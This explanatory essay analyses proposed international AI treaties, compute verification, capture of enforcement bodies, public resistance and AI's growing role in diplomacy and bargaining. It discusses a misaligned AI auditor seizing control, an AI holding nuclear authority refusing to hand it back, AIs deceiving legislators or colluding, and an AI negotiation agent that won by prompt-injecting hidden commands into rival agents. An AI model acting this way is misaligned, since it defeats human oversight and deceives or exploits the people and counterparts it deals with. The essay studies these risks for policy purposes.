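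Several people could stop a dangerous project. A run above 10²² would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and the technical body could pause it later. If a country persisted in cheating, others could disable its chips, which is one reason for gathering the chips in a few known places. AI would make none of these decisions. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Humans would keep control by Chin and colleagues' standard, although two governments would hold most of it.

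Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Delay could also make their draft insufficient, because it controls training. If somebody had already trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, governments would need more intrusive controls on its use as well.

### Plan A and its handover

In its scenario *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a slowdown, which it calls Plan A, instead of a ban. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* describes Plan A as "basically just an arms control deal". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the deal, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design and make them. They also trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect.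 Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and have vast numbers of these AIs work on aligning smarter ones.

Alexander thinks such a deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because arms-control agreements tend not to last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The deal also has to work quickly because either side could cheat. The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and each has to assume that the other is using the remaining 1.5% to build a military AI.

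Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest a rough rule that a hidden project's research speed is proportional to its share of the chips. As an illustration, if the whole stock of chips could reach superintelligence in three months, a hidden project with 1.5% of it would need about 17 years (0.25 ÷ 0.015). This is consistent with their own estimate of somewhat more than a decade. The rule ignores what the hidden project could copy from published research, and Plan A would require companies to publish a great deal of it.

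The two governments would set the terms, and each would regulate its own companies. Other countries would get a share of the benefits but little say. Each of the two powers could also disable or destroy the other's newer chips. Data centres built after the deal would either contain a kill switch controlled by the rival or stand in a third country, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. If the deal collapsed, neither side could race ahead with the chips it had accumulated since the deal began.

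AI does far more in Plan A than in MIRI's draft. AIs from different companies and countries watch one another and report anything suspicious to human monitors, while AI advisers help voters and politicians judge policies. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give AI control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents still make everyday policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. Alexander argues that by then the greatest remaining danger comes from people, who might start a war or attempt a coup.

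Plan A would therefore end by deliberately giving machines the kind of authority over weapons that other writers fear they will gain through deceit or gradual drift. The long period of testing beforehand is a real difference. But it would still be a loss of control if a later government could not take the missiles back, and an AI with the final say could refuse to return them.

Kokotajlo gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. It attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment. The dispute is about which country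 ends up stronger, so better inspections would not settle it.

### One agency for the world's compute

A more centralised approach would put an international organisation in charge. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems that exceed an agreed amount of computation, and would have the parties negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. Governments would keep the power to shut down data centres if the agency's charter only allowed it to inspect them. If the agency owned the chips, it would hold that power itself, and a government that wanted different terms would need to persuade the agency's governing board. The agency might use AI only to count chips, or it might let AI run the data centres.

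In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a similar plan to the United Nations, for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and could count on most of the votes. A country behind in AI could make the same objection to an agency dominated by those ahead. MIRI's draft and Plan A address this by giving China an equal position, but that leaves everyone else with less influence.

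### What inspectors can check

The easiest promise to verify is that chips are off. Inspectors can visit a data centre and confirm that its machines are drawing no power. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this the most reliable method, but it is extremely costly because nobody can use the chips. It also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges for AI agreements. A government can't easily prove that it has no chips beyond those it has shown inspectors. Intelligence agencies would have to search for hidden sites using sales records, electricity use and informers.

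Chips can stay on if governments register them. Under MIRI's draft, each country would list the type, quantity and location of its chips, update the list at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. But a chip in its registered location could still be used for forbidden work, so someone also has to check what it is computing. People can do this while large training runs are rare. In the draft, inspectors read the training code and check that it uses only methods on an approved list. However, giving inspectors more access also lets them steal more, and this conflict between openness and security has hampered arms control before.

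Special hardware could reduce the work and spying needed to verify compliance. A monitoring device sealed in a box with an AI chip would check that each task followed the agreed rules, and inspectors would look for signs that anyone had opened the box. Alexander thinks suitable equipment for Plan A could be ready in one or two years. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant mechanisms exist.

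Checking compliance might begin to depend on AI at this stage. In *AI 2027*, AIs work out how to make the sealed devices tamper-resistant, and it is mostly the AIs who are confident that the scheme will work. Human engineers could still test such a device by trying to break into it. Checking compliance would be much harder if the treaty regulated an AI's goals, which the monitors in the scenario's race ending had no way to check. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest randomly checking an agent's legal judgements against those of a certified third-party AI. Both governments would then have to trust the certified AI, and eventually someone would need a way to check it without relying on another AI.

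Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention using AI-powered lie detectors on officials, which would raise the same problem of trust as their slowdown ending. A treaty that limits computation can therefore rely on human inspectors for much longer than a treaty about how AIs behave.

### The agreements of late 2026

Real diplomacy has produced much weaker commitments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. Still, shared alerts resemble the early steps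 that Scher and colleagues recommend in their staged version of the treaty, which begins with transparency and confidence-building.

On 21 November, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026).

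The United States and China, whose agreement matters most to all these plans, are still arguing about how China develops its models. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American AI on an industrial scale through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026). The two countries are far from agreeing to joint inspections of each other's data centres. The treaty in Veld's story takes less than four weeks, while the Geneva talks took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. Plan A assumes that a series of alarming advances will persuade an American president to act, and without such a shock its timetable looks very optimistic.

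### Who might capture the enforcer

A body strong enough to stop every government from building superintelligence would be worth capturing. A ruler who captured it could use its register of the world's AI chips to find them, and its power to search data centres, monitor researchers and close laboratories would help that ruler eliminate rivals. If both sides of a treaty appointed a misaligned AI as their auditor, it might gain control without needing to escape or fight.

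Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rulers could abuse parts of their treaty, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. A treaty would give governments time to set up better institutions first. Scher and colleagues would also limit the enforcers' powers, make their work transparent and have several countries control them. The comparison is persuasive if the treaty prevents superintelligence, but much less so if whoever captured the enforcement body could stop everyone else's research and secretly continue their own.

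Dividing the powers makes capture harder. The technical body in MIRI's draft would be worth capturing because it can allow exceptions to the limit on training. But either the US or the Chinese government can veto an exception, so a captor would need influence over both. This protects well against a coup in one country, but would do less against two ruling groups that had agreed to keep each other in power, or against colluding AI advisers.

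The danger also depends on what the enforcers are able to do. A captured inspectorate could halt training runs and cause great economic damage, but it could not operate a power grid or fire a missile. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaty-following agents might all connect to a certified server that checks their reasoning. Anyone who corrupted that server could change how both governments' agents behaved. Plan A's kill switches would make seized data centres less useful to a usurper, because the rival country could still destroy the centres, but whoever captured the switches could use them for blackmail. After the handover around 2040, no human authority could overrule the AI that controls the missiles, even if people had misjudged its alignment.

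## The view that society would notice and resist

In the fictional electricity agreement between North and South, operators lose their jobs, both countries close power stations, and a machine rations power by formula, yet nobody strikes or sues. Sceptics find this lack of resistance harder to believe than anything the machines do in the story. People who lose work or a say in how they live have often objected, and a treaty gives them a specific text to oppose and a deadline for opposing it.

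### Feedback that slows things down

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this objection most fully in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He examines two accounts of slow decline, Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms. Both rely only on feedback that makes matters worse, though feedback can also slow a process down. For example, layoffs can lead to a strike, and the strike to a contract that limits the use of AI. Hollywood's writers won such limits in 2023.

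Jedlička thinks these accounts omit such reactions because they describe society as a set of interacting systems, which leaves little room for people who organise and fight. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's Communist Party could restrain AI while controlling what the public hears about it. A change that was completed in one country might stall in another. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality in this respect, because it depicts two rival powers in open confrontation.

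Jedlička expects people to react to AI in opposite ways. Some could turn against systems that watch or direct them, because of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Others may become attached to AI companions or earn their living from the industry. He imagines organised conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines from 1830, but he accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. He also describes how the United States had more than twenty railway gauges before the Union's victory in the Civil War hastened the adoption of one. This supports his claim that politics steers technology, but it also shows how hard it is to change a standard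 once the track is laid.

Resistance to a treaty would therefore have to come early. Before it is signed, opponents need only enough votes to block it, but once the reserve plants have closed, they have to ask the public to accept blackouts. Reactance may come too late, because people feel it only when they notice a loss. Households in South had reliable power for the first fifteen years of the agreement and no reason to think that anyone had taken anything from them.

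### A rupture before the technology arrives

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical point at which AI starts improving itself so fast that society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička proposes "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of that point, whether or not it ever arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank is about to fail, and so make it fail. Beliefs about AI could have the opposite effect, because if enough people expect superintelligence and act to prevent it, it may not arrive. Protest counts as a social singularity only if it becomes strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI.

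Expectations of this kind already affect politics, making some people want to stop AI development and others want to race. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety fears took over public debate in September 2026, after a security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

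Jedlička does not claim to know how a rupture would end. He writes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently, and adds in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest or start it. A rupture could also lead to the treaty, as the drone strike does in Veld's story. In such a crisis, public alarm would help only if it also made people insist on reading the treaty before signing it.

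### Limits that lie outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise the slow spread of AI more than conflict over it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transform societies over decades and through existing institutions. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then decide whether to adopt them and how to reorganise their work. Each stage limits the pace of change. A grid company that bought an excellent dispatch program would still have to test it and retrain its control room staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

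Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument a few months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so people have many chances to intervene between an advance in the laboratory and its effects. Many limits on an AI's power also lie outside the AI. It cannot give itself an operating licence or a key to the substation by improving its own design. A commentary, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, argues that the central dispute is over whether capability brings power, which those who fear superintelligence tend to assume and Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

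Treaties are a difficult case for this argument because several of the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are permissions, which governments can grant by treaty. Ratification can give the machine the licence and the key, and the text can set a date by which every ministry must comply. Some physical limits would remain, such as the year that Veld's AIs have to wait for enough special chips.

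Narayanan and Kapoor also make a reasonable point about forecasts. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. This is a reason to distrust detailed stories about how governments would behave around a treaty, and equally to distrust confident predictions that the public would rise up against one.

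By late 2026 the position had shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Drafting a treaty is open-ended, since no test this year can show whether a rationing formula will suit a country in 2050. AI may therefore be slower to master such work, but people will also find it harder to notice when AI has done it badly.

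Kapoor and colleagues accept that some obstacles should go. When clinical trials hold back new medicines, for example, they ask how to make the trials faster without defeating their purpose. They think institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Applying the same approach to treaties would need care, because a two-year ratification debate delays a treaty but also gives opponents time to organise. If a parliament used AI to finish the debate in a week, opponents would lose much of that time.

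The replies come from people who expect much faster change. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make today's calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology* argues that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. Both replies are stronger against technical limits than legal ones. A more capable AI could design a better control room, but it would still need people to vote for the treaty, so it would have to persuade them, deceive them, or wait until they asked for its help. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a gap, because their 2025 essay does not consider military AI, and every treaty in the AI Futures Project's stories is an attempt to end a military confrontation.

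### If defenders have advanced AI too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects slower progress than *AI 2027* describes but accepts its pace for the sake of argument. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-best should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

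Buterin illustrates this with the biological attack that ends the race story. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, they would now infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. He argues that an AI in a comfortable position would hesitate to launch an attack that might partly fail, though he does not promise that people would win.

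Buterin argues that a person facing a superintelligent persuader should have another AI, perhaps slightly weaker, that runs on their own equipment and works only for them. Equipping whole populations would take too long, but he thinks it could be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and engineers who make the decisions. Senators could then have their own analysts go through a treaty's annexes. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but warns that the military will press for exemptions.

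Kokotajlo answered Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In the AI 2027 story, nobody has a trustworthy second AI to offer the senators, because by 2028 the leading companies have bought or crushed their competitors. China's AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would be right not to trust it. Once the two powers make a deal, "the whole rest of the world gets cut out". France could protect its power grid from hackers and still face an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would be messier than his story, that slower progress would leave more room for defence, and that it is a mistake to assume the only way forward is to build one dominant AI.

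Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, sided with Buterin, arguing that a defender six months behind might still keep up because factories and robots take years to build. Kokotajlo thought six months was probably too far behind. He would feel better about several American companies within three months of one another, so long as at least one had an aligned model. He doubted that any would, because the extra work of aligning a model would delay a company by more than three months.

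Buterin's remedy may have a further problem, because the aligned AI in Veld's story protects only the American side. For the remedy to stop a bad treaty, the opposition and the other side's officials would need their own analysts.

### Who could refuse, and on whose advice

Parliaments have refused treaties of comparable importance. In 1950 the French government proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. Six countries signed the treaty in 1952 and four ratified it, but the French National Assembly blocked it in 1954 by 319 votes to 264. Many deputies disliked giving up control of their army, and they did not need to uncover a plot to oppose the treaty.

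In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 can block it if all 100 take part. But presidents can often avoid that vote. Barack Obama submitted neither the Paris climate agreement nor the nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor pulled out of both. An agreement made without a Senate vote is usually easier to leave, but less so if the country has already rebuilt its grid around it.

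Opposition parties have a motive to find fault with a government's deal. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the opposition candidate does so and still loses ground, partly because the peace treaty is popular. Some parties may also be unprepared. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left as a movement has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. A party with no settled view of AI would have trouble contesting a treaty's technical annex at short notice.

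How much courts can do depends on the country. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court delayed the country's ratification of the European Union's Lisbon Treaty until parliament had passed a law strengthening its own say in European decisions. In 1979, members of the US Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Courts also generally require a plaintiff to show an injury, and a household that gets cheap and reliable electricity from a machine-controlled grid would struggle to do that.

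Governments left out of an agreement between the United States and China may have the strongest reasons to resist it, because they would see two rivals dividing the world's compute between them. Some, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, could obstruct it, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. The United States and China could still offer such countries a share of the benefits, or threaten them.

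All these bodies would probably use AI to examine the treaty, and if they used the same model, they could all miss the same harmful clause. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature, an opposition party, a court, a foreign government and a newspaper each have a 40% chance of spotting the clause and stopping the treaty. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If all five rely on copies of one model that flags the clause either to everyone or to no one, the chance is only 40%. If some use one model and the rest use an unrelated one, it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

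Safety therefore depends on the number of independent advisers, and five institutions may share only one or two. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Ten would be plenty in the example above, but only if they made different mistakes, and models trained in similar ways on similar data might make the same ones.

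Refusals based on people's interests would survive shared advice better than those that depend on technical analysis. A union of grid operators knows that its members will lose their jobs, and an ordinary legislator can understand a clause that forbids governments to switch the machine off. These opponents might still lose, since the same AI could help the government find concessions that split them, but they would not first have to detect a deception. Shared advice would most weaken the checks on sealed chips, on the enforcing AI's goals, and on what a formula will do after twenty years. In the AI Futures Project's stories, the harm is hidden in the enforcing AI's goals, while in the drift view it comes from the formula.

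### Opposition at the end of 2026

Americans have become very wary of AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Jedlička would expect such differences, which mean that a treaty might meet much more resistance in some countries than in others.

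The worry also crosses party lines. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both praised the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and that a congressman held the book up in the chamber. Even the head of a leading AI company, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, is asking for legislation. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an essay in which he lists five things the legislation should include.

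Congress has acted on little of this so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They mainly regulate AI companies, whereas the AI that enforced a treaty would belong to governments. A president who had promised another country that the US would block models could even find such a regulator useful.

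Opponents have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to stop further work on the most advanced models (Claims Journal, November 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Their case rests on California's laws against unfair business practices, which would be of little use against a treaty between states. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts another 142 American copyright cases over AI training. In one of them, the US government filed a statement supporting the AI companies' position. These suits show that people will use the courts against AI, but none has tested whether a court would block an agreement that the government wanted.

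The opponents belong to separate movements. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, recalls asking at a book talk why campaigners against human extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centres. The audience laughed. The speaker, the technology critic Paris Marx, has called the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that helps AI companies advertise their products. A treaty could satisfy one group while ignoring the other, for instance by banning larger models but leaving existing data centres in place.

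### Why a popular peace could pass anyway

Opposition to AI could turn into support for the treaty. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast will probably like an agreement that slows it down, and someone who fears for human survival has reason to welcome an end to an arms race. The treaty in Veld's story does shut down most of the world's AI chips. To resist it, voters would have to object to its enforcement annex while supporting its main purpose. The polls measure attitudes to AI in general, so they cannot show how many voters would do that. Public hostility would probably help more against a treaty that openly gave machines control of missiles or power stations.

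Suspicion also has to spread before it can stop anything. Kokotajlo made this point in his exchange with Davidson, who thought that a company's staff would notice if their AI kept failing to produce useful defences. Kokotajlo compared the staff to the public today. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, yet they can't easily tell whether a company is dangerous or just behaves a little differently from how they would like. Some of the staff would conclude that the AI was evil, but too few to get it shut down. The same could happen in a parliament if forty members distrusted a treaty annex but none could prove that anything was wrong with it.

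Those who expect gradual disempowerment can answer Jedlička that resistance has worked partly because rulers needed the people who resisted. A strike hurts an employer who depends on the strikers. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent a revolution. He replies that today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals who can organise well. That should help them while their skills are scarce, but much less once AI can do the same work. Another answer comes from Critch's story of the automated companies, in which countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind. This answer is weaker in the case of a treaty, because the countries that signed could all accept the same rules.

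Society may also have little time to resist. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Jedlička's mechanisms may need years or decades. If Christiano is right, a mass movement would have to form faster than almost any in history, and its most likely demand would be an emergency agreement.

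Jedlička accepts that if progress were slower, society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. For a treaty, when the unrest came would matter as much as how large it was. In the tenth year, a crowd outside South's ministry could have saved the operators' jobs for a few cents per household. In the twenty-fifth year, it could bring down the government, but the next minister would still face several winters of blackouts if South left the treaty.

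## Could AI systems steer talks between states and strike a hidden deal?

An AI system could shape a treaty by influencing what the negotiators write, and one AI adviser trusted by one delegation would be enough. A hidden deal would require much more, because AI systems working for rival governments would have to make contact, agree on something at those governments' expense, and then keep to it. Diplomats already give AI some opportunities to influence talks, and researchers have measured how well it bargains. There is much less evidence about hidden deals, so the argument over them is still mostly theoretical.

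### Preparing for talks

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists that AI helps with preparing for negotiations. He said a user can load in data, ask what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He also warned that people must always check the results. He did not say that any particular agreement had been produced this way. The Russian news agency Prime reported his remarks in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (ПРАЙМ, 2026).

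It isn't clear which AI Dmitriev had in mind. He praised Russian models, but *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (АПН, 2026), from another Russian outlet, points out that he had recently mentioned discussing Russia with Grok, an American chatbot. A delegation that used a rival country's model to work out its position would be showing its questions to a foreign company and relying on that company's answers.

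American diplomats use AI in similar ways, mostly for ordinary office work. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, condense diplomatic cables and draft strategic recommendations, finishing several days of work in an afternoon. Ten teams of diplomats also built ten training tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation, in a six-hour contest. *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (Nextgov/FCW) reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people to use generative AI.

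AI could also influence talks through neutral staff. A Russian foreign ministry official says that, as far as the ministry knows, the UN Secretariat uses AI to translate, summarise meetings, draft and edit papers, and analyse documents (Верпета, *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ*, 2026). In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn and used AI to set priorities and look for common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). Such small delegations probably have the most to gain from AI, since large ministries already employ a specialist for each annex.

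The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Negotiation Forum* describes an event in January 2026 at which researchers and diplomats met online to map such uses and their risks. The theme of the next meeting, in January 2027, is "From AI Adoption to Workflow Integration". The forum now asks what happens to human judgement and negotiating experience as AI becomes part of professional practice.

AI models often give poor advice on peace negotiations. In June 2025 the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace negotiations, put real problems from Syria, Sudan and Mexico to six leading models, and two teams of five researchers rated the answers. IFIT's *innovations in peace negotiations and conflict resolution* says that all the major models gave dangerous advice without basic checks that any human mediator would consider essential. Five of the six had improved a year later, but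 the best, ChatGPT, still scored only 47 out of 100, and three scored between 30 and 32. Local peacemakers nonetheless increasingly use these models as frontline advisers, according to IFIT (2026). IFIT urges companies to improve both the models' training and their standing instructions, so the low scores may partly reflect the chatbots' default behaviour.

### Holding the pen

An adviser who drafts an agreement has more influence than one who only helps negotiators prepare, because everyone else then responds to the draft. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote a single draft agreement between Egypt and Israel and revised it more than twenty times as each side objected. Both delegations could reject any sentence, but they spent their time arguing over text the Americans had written.

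AI can already mediate between people who disagree. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects their private opinions and drafts a statement they might all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator, and the groups moved closer to agreement, according to a summary in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). Several statements might have satisfied the same group, and the machine chose which one its members saw. An AI drafting a treaty could likewise choose which of two acceptable formulas for sharing electricity the states see.

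In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously approved an ordinance about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had drafted it. Its sponsor revealed this only afterwards. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and review its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The Porto Alegre ordinance was short and harmless, and any councillor could have understood it. A treaty annex gets closer scrutiny from more people, but far fewer of them could understand it.

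AI may also help ministers defend a text. On 29 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began a trial of a tool that drafts ministers' answers to questions in parliament. About 180,000 officials can use it, according to AiSeek's *Digital Agency offers prototype AI tool to help draft Diet answers* (2026). If a similar model drafted both a treaty and ministers' answers about it, legislators who asked about an obscure clause could get an answer written by the same model that wrote the clause.

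### Deciding and enforcing

No government has announced that it let an AI system accept treaty terms on its behalf. People seem to want to keep such decisions. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 participants, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better results when the AI negotiated for them. If that holds in diplomacy, governments that keep the decision will get worse results, and a finance ministry might eventually question whether control is worth it.

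Using AI to enforce treaties has come closer to official policy. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate, and the United States itself rejected a draft system of inspections in 2001. Trump did not explain in the speech how the AI system would work. It would decide very little if it only flagged suspicious laboratories for human inspectors, but if its findings triggered sanctions automatically, it would have great influence over a treaty it had no part in writing.

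*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises a related problem. If two states sign an arms agreement and each uses its own model to help make military decisions, neither can check whether the other's model would escalate in a crisis, because no method exists. Each state might intend to keep the agreement and still be unable to reassure the other.

### How well AI systems bargain

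In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that reached human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and may break any promise. Its language model wrote the messages, while separate planning software chose the moves. Across 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human players' average. Wongkamjan and colleagues, whose work is discussed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), later found that Cicero's success came mainly from better strategy and less from its skill in communicating. An AI adviser might therefore get good terms by planning further ahead than the other delegation, without being especially charming or deceitful.

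General-purpose models can now negotiate without special training. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often but got less out of the deals they made, while those with assertive instructions got more.

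The entry that won the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages for the opposing AIs to follow. This made them reveal their bargaining positions, and the entry then pressed for terms close to their limits. They rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. The entry with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and protected its notes from such attacks. It reached a deal 81% of the time and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for what it won. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, so newer ones may be harder to trick. But a delegation's AI has to read every draft the other side sends, and any of them could contain hidden commands.

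AI negotiators do not always outperform people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning et al., 2025) compared 216 people, several leading language models and some purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. People and language models made similar total gains within their own groups. The models tended to make cautious offers with concessions, which other models usually accepted, while people made offers in line with norms of fairness and were refused more often. The statistical agents gained the most, with aggressive offers that others often rejected.

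*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested language models on supply contracts in which the parties had private information. The more capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the experiment most relevant to unequal states. Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, and nobody intervened once the bargaining had started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some people were represented by Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, and others by a much smaller one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38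 in another.

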